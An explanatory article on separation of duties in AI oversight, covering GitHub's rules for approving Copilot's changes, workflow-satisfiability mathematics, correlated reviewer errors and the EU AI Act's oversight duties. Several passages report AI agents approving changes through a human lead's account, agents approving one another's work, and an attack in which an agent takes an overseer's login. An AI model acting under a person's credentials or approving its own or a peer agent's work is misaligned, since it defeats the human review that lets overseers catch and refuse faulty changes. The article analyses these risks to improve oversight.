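# AI oversight when the overseer and the overseen are the same party

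## What separation of duties is for, and who oversees whom

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that one party builds or runs an AI system while another watches it, looks for mistakes and can stop it. Sometimes the same party does both. For example, a software developer working alone might ask a coding agent (an AI system that writes, tests and submits software changes by itself) to add a feature to a program. The agent writes and submits the code, and the same developer who requested it skims it, approves it and releases it to customers.

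Software teams guard against this by reviewing each other's changes. Someone who wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change, instead of editing the code directly. Colleagues can comment, ask for corrections or submit an approval, which records that they accept the change. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, a project's administrators can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a change into the shared code.

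GitHub also has its own coding agent, Copilot, so it has had to decide whose approval counts when an AI wrote the change. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. This is probably because whoever asks for a change is in effect one of its authors. A developer working alone has no other reviewer, and can either leave the requirement on and be unable to merge the change, or turn it off and approve the change alone.

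### Where the idea comes from

GitHub's requirement is an example of separation of duties, splitting a task so that no single person can complete it alone. A common form is the two-person rule, under which someone other than the person who did the work must approve it. The standard definition for US federal agencies comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Under GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, last revised in 2025, managers should have different people authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets involved, so that "no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event."

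Separation of duties is an old practice in bookkeeping. At the royal granaries of ancient Egypt, two scribes kept independent records of what came in and what went out, and a third scribe compared the two. In *Accounting Control*, Mepham (1986) traces the English word "control" to "counter roll", a second roll that a clerk could check against the first.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included separation of duties among their design principles for secure computers, calling it "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that opens with one. Once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the keys in different places and give each to a different person, program or organization, so that no single mishap, trick or disloyal keyholder is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit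 boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

Separation of duties got its own name in computer security in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security. Military computer security had mostly been about keeping secrets. They pointed out that businesses worry more about someone altering the books, by mistake or on purpose, and have long guarded against this by dividing the work among several people. Their most basic rule was that a person who creates or certifies a procedure for changing data should not be allowed to run it on live data. The paper prompted specialists to meet that October to work on its subject, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

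The division of duties can change from one transaction to the next. A clerk may prepare one payment voucher and pay out on another, as long as nobody does both for the same voucher. Two developers who review each other's pull requests follow this pattern, which works well for very small teams but requires at least two people.

### What a second person adds

A second person supplies fresh judgment, the power to refuse, deterrence of abuse, and testimony about what happened. These are easy to mistake for a single function because a good colleague provides all four at once.

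The familiar reason to separate duties is fresh judgment. Someone who did not do the work has not already convinced themselves that it is right, and may test it in a way the author did not think of. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead and coding agents do much of the programming. After an agent-built change passed its automated tests, one of the two other engineers reran them on a local machine, and one test failed in three runs out of five. The engineer described the first pass as "green by luck", and the fix went in before the merge.

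A reviewer's judgment changes little if the reviewer cannot stop a change. Requiring approval before a merge gives reviewers that power, but they can easily give it away. The same engineer at Bashi AI approved two other changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed first has to withhold approval, because a condition written in a comment does not block the merge.

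Separation of duties deters abuse even before anybody checks anything. A person who expects a colleague to look is less likely to try something, and GAO counts a higher likelihood of detection as a deterrent to fraud. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access to something. Such a rule discourages abuse by making room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. GAO concedes that separation of duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two employees can collude. But collusion requires a would-be thief to find an accomplice and trust that person to keep quiet.

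When duties are separated, a second person can give their own account of a release that goes wrong. A developer who worked alone can offer only their memory and the logs, which they may have been able to edit.

### Honest error and bad intent

GAO says the purpose of separation of duties is to reduce the risk of "error, misuse, or fraud". Grouping these risks together is reasonable for a large agency, since the same second signature helps with all of them, but error and abuse are separate problems for one person working alone.

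A lone developer can do quite a lot to catch honest mistakes. They can reread a change the next morning, write down the expected result before running the code, keep automated tests, or ask a different AI model to look for faults. These checks do not replace a colleague, because the same misunderstanding can affect the request, the code and the tests. But they recover some of the fresh judgment a colleague would bring, because an honest developer wants to find the mistake and has no reason to switch the checks off.

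A check that a person sets up alone does not protect against that person's bad intent, because the same person can remove it. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that even a computer with a single user might have devices that prevent mistakes, but that devices the user can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection". A lone developer can require an approval on Monday, drop the requirement for one merge on Tuesday, and restore it a few seconds later. Refusal, deterrence and testimony all depend on somebody whom the first person does not control, so they are almost entirely lost when there is nobody else.

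Separation of duties guards against more than dishonest developers. If an honest developer can write, approve and release changes alone, anyone who steals their password can do the same. Requiring a second person's approval is partly meant to prevent this. It also matters because developers can skip a self-imposed check whenever they like, and many who are neither mistaken nor malicious will sometimes release a change on a Friday evening knowing that it needs a proper review.

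When an office has too few staff to divide the work practically, GAO tells managers to design alternative controls that reduce the risk of fraud, waste or abuse. Auditors call these compensating controls. How effective a control one person can find depends on whether it has to catch mistakes or stop a determined insider.

### Who oversees whom

AI oversight involves more roles than the author and reviewer of a pull request. The table lists the main ones and who fills them in the opening example. Laws such as the EU's AI Act define some of these roles in their own terms.

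| Role | What it involves | In the opening example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model and decides what it can do | An outside AI company |
| Operator | Sets up the AI system, gives it tasks and controls its settings | The lone developer |
| User | Works with the system or relies on its output | The lone developer |
| Overseer | Notices when the system goes wrong, and stops it | The lone developer |
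| AI system | Does the work | The coding agent |

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, arrange a similar set of roles by rank. The overseer needs more authority than the AI system to be able to intervene in it, and management ranks above the overseer. An outside advisory board supplies guidelines but has no access to the system. The paper also takes four requirements for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer must understand the system and the consequences of intervening ("epistemic access"), be able to change what the system does ("causal power"), control their own actions without being exhausted or threatened ("self-control"), and want to do the job properly ("fitting intentions").

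By that list, a lone developer can be a passable overseer. They may know the project better than anyone, can halt the agent at any moment, and have no boss pressuring them. The developer may well have good intentions too, but these are harder to establish because nobody else is in a position to notice if they lapse.

Roles already overlap in ordinary institutions. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye clinic where an AI system reads retinal scans and suggests diagnoses. The doctors both use the system and oversee it. A clinic usually has a medical head and a business head above them, but in a smaller clinic one person may hold both posts. The example can be extended to a doctor who owns the practice and reads the scans alone. That doctor is the user, the overseer and the overseer's superior, so only outside bodies are left to provide a separate check.

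### Three ways the roles merge

In software, people often approve their own work, even when no AI is involved. *Merged, Not Measured*, a 2026 study of performance fixes by coding agents, compared pull requests from agents with pull requests from people in the same projects. It reports that 61% of the human pull requests without a third party's approval were merged anyway, and that the author did the merging in 88% of those cases. In one project, Airbyte, a third party approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, and the authors merged 136 of the other 145. These figures count only recorded approvals, so colleagues may have reviewed some of the changes without leaving a record. Even so, many projects evidently let authors approve their own work.

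The merger in the opening example is a little different, because the person who directs the AI is also its only overseer. The developer did not write the code and so has some distance from it. If the agent misread the request, deleted a file it should have kept or faked a test result, the developer has a fair chance of noticing and no motive to hide it. The developer is therefore a second party checking the agent, but nobody is there to catch a mistake in the request or to ask whether the developer should have made that request at all. GitHub's rule on Copilot treats the person and the agent as one side for approval, which is right if the worry is the person and rather harsh if the worry is only the agent. Much of the disagreement about whether one human "in the loop" is enough arises because some people are worried about the person and others about the agent.

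One actor can also be on both sides of a check by using two accounts. Computers identify people by their accounts. An account, which Saltzer and Schroeder call a "principal", is "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A two-person rule on GitHub therefore checks for two accounts, on the assumption that a different person is behind each. That assumption failed at Bashi AI. From 3 October 2026 to the end of the study, 263 changes went into the main code, excluding automatic updates from a software bot, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji found that for 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's own account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of being an agent's work.

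Manji decided on some of the 71 changes and the agent only passed the decision on, while Manji left others to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so even where the judgment was sound, there is no evidence of whose it was. Ditz and colleagues describe an attack that bypasses human oversight completely, in which an AI agent obtains an overseer's login and acts under the overseer's name. At Bashi AI, the intended workflow was for agents to act through the lead's account.

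Using separate accounts to write and approve code does not ensure independent review, because both accounts can run on the same model. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's automated reviewer submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. If a team turns it on and also uses a coding agent built on the same model, one copy of the model may approve what another copy wrote, and both are likely to miss the same mistakes.

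## Why one person cannot satisfy a two-person rule

Whether a team has enough people to follow its own rules is partly a matter of counting, and computer scientists have worked out how to count. They mostly had large organizations in mind, with many employees and rules, but their definitions are easy to apply to a team of one or two.

### Nobody may hold every permission

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, gives a precise definition of separation of duties. A permission is the right to take one action in a computer system, such as authorizing a payment. Suppose a task needs n permissions, and whoever sets the policy picks a number k from 2 to n. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users has all n permissions between them, so at least k people must cooperate to finish the task. In a two-person rule, k is 2, so no single user may hold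 every permission.

Li and colleagues borrow the example of buying goods from Clark and Wilson. The task has four steps: placing the order, checking the invoice against it, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorizing the payment. They suggest requiring at least three people for the whole task and forbidding anyone to both place the order and authorize the payment. They describe an office where Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can place orders and check invoices. Neither can both order and authorize payment, but together they hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a task that should require three.

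If a firm has a two-person rule but only one employee, either the employee holds all n permissions and the firm is breaking the rule, or the employee lacks at least one and nobody can finish the task. More care or different software would not change this. The lone developer on GitHub faces the same choice, and must either leave a change unmerged or switch off the approval requirement.

### The work also has to get done

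Li, Tripunitara and Wang point out in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* that a firm can satisfy a separation rule simply by giving nobody any permissions, but then no task gets done. They therefore define an opposing requirement, resiliency, which they first formulated after Hurricane Katrina. In its simplest form, it requires that when any s users are absent, the remaining users together still hold all the necessary permissions. If resiliency were the only requirement, a firm could easily satisfy it by giving everybody every permission.

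If a task must require at least k people, and the team must still be able to do it with any s members absent, the team needs at least k + s members. In a smaller team, s absences leave fewer than k people. If they can still do the task, the team has broken the separation rule, and if they can't, it has failed the resiliency requirement. A team with a two-person rule therefore needs at least three people to keep working when one is ill.

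Three people are enough to maintain a two-person rule when one is absent, provided the task has at least three permissions. In an office that issues funds, for example, Alice and Bob can endorse requests, Alice and Carl can issue checks, and Bob and Carl can log the transactions. Nobody holds all three permissions, but any two people together do. If the task has only two permissions, the team needs four people, because nobody may hold both and each permission needs a spare holder. Delegation reduces this to three people if Carl normally has neither permission and receives the permission of whichever colleague is absent.

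A two-person firm can follow a two-person rule only while both people are at work. When one goes on holiday, the other, like a lone developer, has to stop releasing changes or suspend the rule.

### An example with four steps

Real rules often restrict who may do particular pairs of steps rather than set a total number of people. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li describe a workflow as a set of steps, a list of who may perform each step, and constraints such as "different people must do these two". The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether every step can be assigned to an authorized person without breaking any constraint. Sometimes no such assignment exists. In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, dos Santos and Ranise (2017) warn that rules meant to prevent fraud can leave work that nobody can complete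 without a violation.

Suppose a small software team has four steps: write a change, review it, release it, and administer the rules, which means deciding what approvals a change needs and who has which permissions. The team adopts four constraints:

- The writer and the reviewer must differ, so that nobody approves their own change.
- The writer and the administrator must differ, so that an author cannot switch off the review.
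- The reviewer and the administrator must differ, so that a reviewer cannot weaken the duty to review.
- The releaser and the administrator must differ, so that whoever ships a change cannot alter the conditions for shipping it.

Writing, reviewing and administering must each go to a different person, so the team needs at least three people. It does not need a fourth, because the writer or the reviewer can also do the release. If the team lets one person both review and administer, two people are enough. The table assumes everyone is qualified for every step.

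| Team | All four constraints | Without the review–administer constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One person | No valid plan | No valid plan |
| Two people | No valid plan | Ana writes and releases; Ben reviews and administers |
| Three people | Ana writes and releases; Ben reviews; Chloe administers | The same plan works |

The problem is closely related to coloring a map so that neighboring countries differ, with steps as the countries and people as the colors. Wang and Li use this connection to prove that workflow satisfiability is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. This hardly matters to a small team, because two people and four steps allow only 16 plans, which anyone can check by hand. None of the 16 satisfies all four constraints, but two work once the team drops the review–administer constraint. With one person, the only plan fails if the rules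 require different people for even one pair of steps.

Two people would be enough if the team let the writer review, let the writer administer the rules, or let the reviewer administer them. The mathematics does not determine which constraint to drop, but the last option looks mildest because someone other than the author still examines each change.

It is less mild than the table suggests. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri assume that holding one permission never gives someone another. Ben breaks that assumption because, as an administrator who can grant permissions, he could give himself the right to write and release code. The plan protects the team from Ana's mistakes and Ben's absent-mindedness, but it protects them from a dishonest Ben only if something he does not control limits or records his changes to the rules. The same is true of Chloe in the three-person team.

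### Choosing the least bad plan

When no valid plan exists, the work usually goes ahead anyway, and someone has to decide which rule to break. In *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, Crampton, Gutin and Karapetyan (2015) give each violation a numerical penalty that estimates its risk, then look for the complete plan with the lowest total, which is zero if a valid plan exists.

Suppose the software team assigns a penalty to each broken constraint: 10 for letting the writer review, 6 for letting the writer administer, 4 for letting the releaser administer, and 3 for letting the reviewer administer. These figures are invented, and any team could choose its own. Two people can use the penalties to choose between bad plans. Their lowest total is 3, for the plan in the table, where Ben reviews and administers. A lone developer has only one possible plan, which breaks all four constraints for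 a total of 23.

One way for a lone developer to reduce the cost is to find another person. Crampton and colleagues also assign a cost to giving a step to someone who is not authorized to do it, and mention that an organization might set this cost higher for external contractors than for its own staff. If letting an outsider see and review the code costs 5, the developer's total drops from 23 to 15, which is 5 for the outsider plus 6 and 4 for still administering the rules alone. Whether that is a good trade depends on how sensitive the code is. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) treats the two kinds of cost as separate objectives instead of adding them, which suits a developer who cannot say how much secrecy a review is worth.

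The other way is to keep the plan and add compensating controls, which make a violation less dangerous. For example, an automatic rollback might lower the risk score of an unreviewed release from 10 to 7, but the developer would still be breaking the same four constraints.

### Why extra accounts do not help

A lone developer can easily satisfy the formula by adding users, because the definition, like GitHub's approval rule, counts accounts rather than the people behind them. If the developer opens a second account and gives one account permission to write and the other permission to approve, no single user holds every permission. An AI agent with its own account could also serve as the second user.

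A person can evade a badly enforced rule even with a single account. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe an employee who places an order, loses the permission to order, receives the permission to pay, and then pays for that same order. The employee never held both permissions at once. Some systems only stop users from activating two conflicting roles in one session, so a user can log in as an author, write, log out, and log in again as an approver. A lone developer who writes a change and then acts as its reviewer is doing much the same thing.

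One person using two accounts defeats the purpose of the rule. Clark and Wilson wanted different people to carry out the parts of a transaction because a computer cannot directly check whether its records match the world. The person in the warehouse has seen the goods and the person in accounts has seen the invoice, so a false record has to get past people who know different things. A second account gives its owner no new information, and it adds no other person who could refuse the transaction or act as a witness to it.

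Even two different people may be too close to guard against each other's fraud. Wang and Li point out that collusion is much more likely between close relatives, and they let a policy require that two steps go to people with no conflict of interest. A company run by a married couple may therefore satisfy a two-person rule but get rather little protection against fraud, although each spouse can still catch the other's typing errors.

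AI agents make it easier to satisfy a two-person rule formally while defeating its purpose, because one operator can create as many agents as the rule requires. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an industry analysis that says people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". The paper concludes that formal separation becomes self-approval where agents may approve one another. In a 2015 model by Crampton and colleagues, a step may start with a human user or with "a software agent acting under the control of a human user", which suggests addressing the problem by counting the agent's step as the human's.

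The practical remedy is to count owners instead of accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent's identity to a named owner who answers for its configuration and behavior, and barring agents from using shared credentials or those of the person they work for. This makes it clear who is behind each action and, in a one-person firm, that every action has the same owner.

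### What a second check is worth

An agent that cannot satisfy a two-person rule may still catch mistakes. How many it catches depends on how often it misses them and whether it misses the same ones as the first checker.

Suppose a developer reads a change and misses a given fault with probability q1, and a second checker misses it with probability q2. The chance that both miss it is

q1·q2 + ρ·√(q1(1−q1)·q2(1−q2))

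The product q1·q2 is the chance that both checkers would miss the fault if their misses were unrelated. The rest of the formula adds the effect of correlated errors, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same mistakes. The correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same faults.

If each checker misses 30% of faults, the first lets through 30 of every 100. The table shows how many of those 30 faults each second checker would stop.

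| Second checker | Faults both miss, per 100 | Faults the second checker stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, ρ = 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Reads everything, ρ = 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| Reads everything, ρ = 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Approves 80% of changes unread, otherwise independent | 25.8 | 4.2 |

The last row describes a colleague who approves 80% of changes without reading them. This colleague misses every fault in those changes and 30% of the faults in the rest, for an overall miss rate of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86. Multiplying this by the first checker's miss rate of 0.3 gives 0.258.

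Under the formula, which covers only honest mistakes, inattention and correlation have the same effect. If two reviewers are equally good at finding faults in what they read, one who approves 80% of changes unread stops exactly as many faults as one who reads everything but has a correlation of 0.8 with the developer. An AI reviewer that reads every change and shares half of the developer's blind spots (ρ = 0.5) would stop more faults than an independent colleague who reads one change in five.

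Checkers' errors can be correlated for several reasons. The second checker may have seen the first one's answer, as a nurse might when double-checking a colleague's dose calculation, or two AI models may have learned from the same material. Errors can also be correlated between checkers who never communicate, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 50%. Each checker misses 30% overall, but both miss 13 faults per 100, rather than the 9 expected if their errors were uncorrelated. This is a correlation of about 0.19.

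### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s some engineers relied on independence to make software safe. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs in its slat and flap controls, and engineers had proposed similar designs for nuclear reactors.

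In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

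Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed on every one of those cases too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once in the million cases. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59, the highest possible for two programs with those failure rates. Other pairs never failed together. Coming from different universities did not guarantee that two programs would fail independently, and some of these pairs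 were far more alike than others.

The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Several overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the student with the most experience in this kind of programming shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

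Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected strongly. They said the students in the experiment had worked without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. In their own six-version experiment, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

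In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in UCLA's experiments. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that programmers had less room to differ. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but a later experiment is harder to dismiss. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities. According to the reply, the team reached the same conclusion about independence.

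Second versions can still be useful despite both results. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million cases, while a majority of a group of three failed together only about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but if failures had been independent, the majority would have failed only about once in a million cases. The critics were right that redundancy can work, and Knight and Leveson never denied it. They objected to calculating its benefit by assuming independence.

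The assumption is also hard to check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify it for software that must almost never fail. A lone developer has a similar problem, because a small project rarely produces enough known faults to estimate ρ.

Most people used to avoid N-version programming because writing three versions takes about three times the work. Language models have greatly reduced that work, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people starting to experiment with the method again. One person can now get three versions of a program in an afternoon and compare their answers. However, Knight and Leveson gave their students a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment. A lone developer's three versions will usually start from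 a request that nobody else has read, and if that request is wrong, all three may give the same wrong answer.

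## What AI oversight rules require when one party holds every role

Some AI rules require a second person to check the work, and some let people check their own. Many do neither, because their drafters seem to have pictured an organization with plenty of staff. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, has provisions of all three kinds.

The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. These duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, develops an AI system or has someone else develop it, then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. The operator in the opening example is roughly a deployer. The law firm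 Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on deployers* that one firm can be both provider and deployer.

### How many overseers the Act requires

*Article 14*, on human oversight, is mostly about design. In the European Commission's official online copy, it requires providers to build high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

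One overseer is probably enough under the general rules in Article 14, which refer to "persons" but set no minimum number. Lawmakers wrote "at least two" in a later paragraph of the article, where they wanted two people. The article also does not prohibit the person who built the system, or the person who uses it every day, from being its overseer.

Deployers have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They can decide how to organize their own staff for this. The word "assign" suggests a manager choosing a suitable employee, and the demand for authority makes most sense for an employee who may have to overrule colleagues. A sole trader can assign the job to themselves. They already have full authority and can get the training, but it is hard to see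 where the support would come from.

Larger firms may not do much better. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a common gap in which teams asked for proof of oversight point to an organizational chart and assume it is enough. The chart shows who has the job but not whether that person could do it.

### The one clear two-person rule

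Article 14(5) does require a second person for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to *Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

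The same recital makes the rule easier to satisfy. The two people may come from different organizations, and one may be the person operating the system. Separate entries in the system's automatic log can be enough to record what they did. A security guard working alone could therefore comply by having somebody at another company check each match, but could not lawfully act on any match without such a partner.

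The word "separately" leaves some room for weak checks. It prevents one person from confirming twice, but it does not expressly prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer before giving their own. A second check is less useful if it starts from someone else's conclusion.

EU or national law can waive the second verification as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police forces and border agencies usually have enough staff for a second check, and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. A one-person security company gets no such exception, even though it has no second person to do the check.

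### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Before a provider markets a high-risk system or puts it into service, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, who carries out the assessment depends on what the system is for. For most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, the provider does it alone. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws.

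Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out a short self-assessment procedure with three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system (the written procedures it follows to design, test and monitor its AI) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation.

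One person can write all of these documents and then check them. The check may turn up a missing test or an out-of-date description, but probably not a requirement that person misunderstood.

Outside assessment is far more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's procedures and documentation, and can get full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. It must refuse a certificate to a system that does not comply, and give detailed reasons. After approval, it carries out periodic audits and decides whether changes to the system require a new assessment.

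A notified body therefore serves every purpose of having a second person: fresh judgment, the power to refuse, deterrence, and an account of events that the provider did not write. Self-assessment produces a file that an authority may later ask to see. That possibility gives the provider some reason not to lie in the file, but nobody has to read it before the system is used on people.

Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

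### What applies now, and what small firms are spared

Very little of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

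The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized enterprises (firms with fewer than 250 staff that stay under certain financial limits) meet parts of the Act's quality management requirement in a simplified way. Originally, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, could do this. To qualify, a firm must have no partner or linked enterprises, so a three-person subsidiary of a large group is excluded. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts firms may simplify.

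Small and medium-sized firms may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Fines for these firms are capped at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The Omnibus extends both provisions to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms that have outgrown the smaller category but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

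Each of these reliefs reduces what a firm has to write or pay. None of them concerns who does the overseeing, and the Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It also kept a limit on how far a small firm can scale back its quality management system. The system should be proportionate to the provider's size, but providers must still "respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection required".

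### A three-person firm and its hiring tool

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own a small software firm that gets more job applications than they can read. Ana builds a tool on top of a commercial AI system to score CVs, and Ben uses the scores to decide whom to interview. They never sell the tool.

The tool is high-risk because recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* notes. The firm is the tool's deployer because Ben uses it at work. The firm is also the provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organization that takes on a provider's duties when it uses somebody else's AI to build an agent that sifts CVs. The tool remains high-risk even if Ben reads every score before acting on it, because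 systems with a human in the loop are not exempt.

As provider, the firm must design the tool so that someone can oversee it, set up a quality management system, write the technical documentation and assess its own conformity. It qualifies for the simplified form and the simplified quality system, and does not need a notified body. As deployer, it must follow the instructions for use, assign a competent overseer, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months.

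If the firm had sold the tool to another company, these requirements would create a rough separation of duties between the two. The customer would compare the tool's behavior with the instructions and report problems to people who had not seen them. Here Ana writes the instructions that Ben follows, and when Ben finds a problem, he has to report it to Ana, as the provider. Lawmakers knew that one party can hold both roles, since the Omnibus refers to deployers that "are also the provider", but only to settle which authority supervises them.

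The firm still has some duties to outsiders. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the tool appears to present a risk even when Ben follows the instructions, the firm must stop using it and inform the national authority. It must also report serious incidents. Outsiders may therefore learn about the tool, but mostly after it has started scoring people, and the firm itself decides whether a problem is serious enough to report.

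Ana may be able to get outside evidence from the company whose AI system she built on. When somebody turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus requires the original company to provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original company has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Ana should check for such a clause before she starts.

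The Act allows Ana to build the tool, certify it and oversee it herself. With three people, the firm can do better with little extra effort. Chloe could carry out the conformity assessment and act as overseer, since she neither wrote the tool nor benefits directly from having fewer CVs to read. To do this effectively, she would need to understand how the tool scores people, have time to read some of the CVs it rejects, and be able to suspend it when Ana and Ben disagree. If Chloe and Ben later left, Ana could take over their roles and the firm would still technically comply with the oversight rules.

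The high-risk duties may never apply if the firm starts using the tool before 2 December 2027 and does not change its design. Replacing the underlying AI model would probably count as a significant change and make the duties apply.

### Codes, standards and state laws

Several other rules deal more directly with who does the checking. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that develop models such as those behind chatbots. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the company must allow for the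 extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This duty is a kind of compensating control that would also suit small firms, since a developer who cannot get a second opinion could at least leave a wider margin for error.

In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organizations of any size. Its Measure 1.3 recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Ana's firm could meet this recommendation by involving Chloe. A lone developer has no such internal expert and would have to find an independent assessor.

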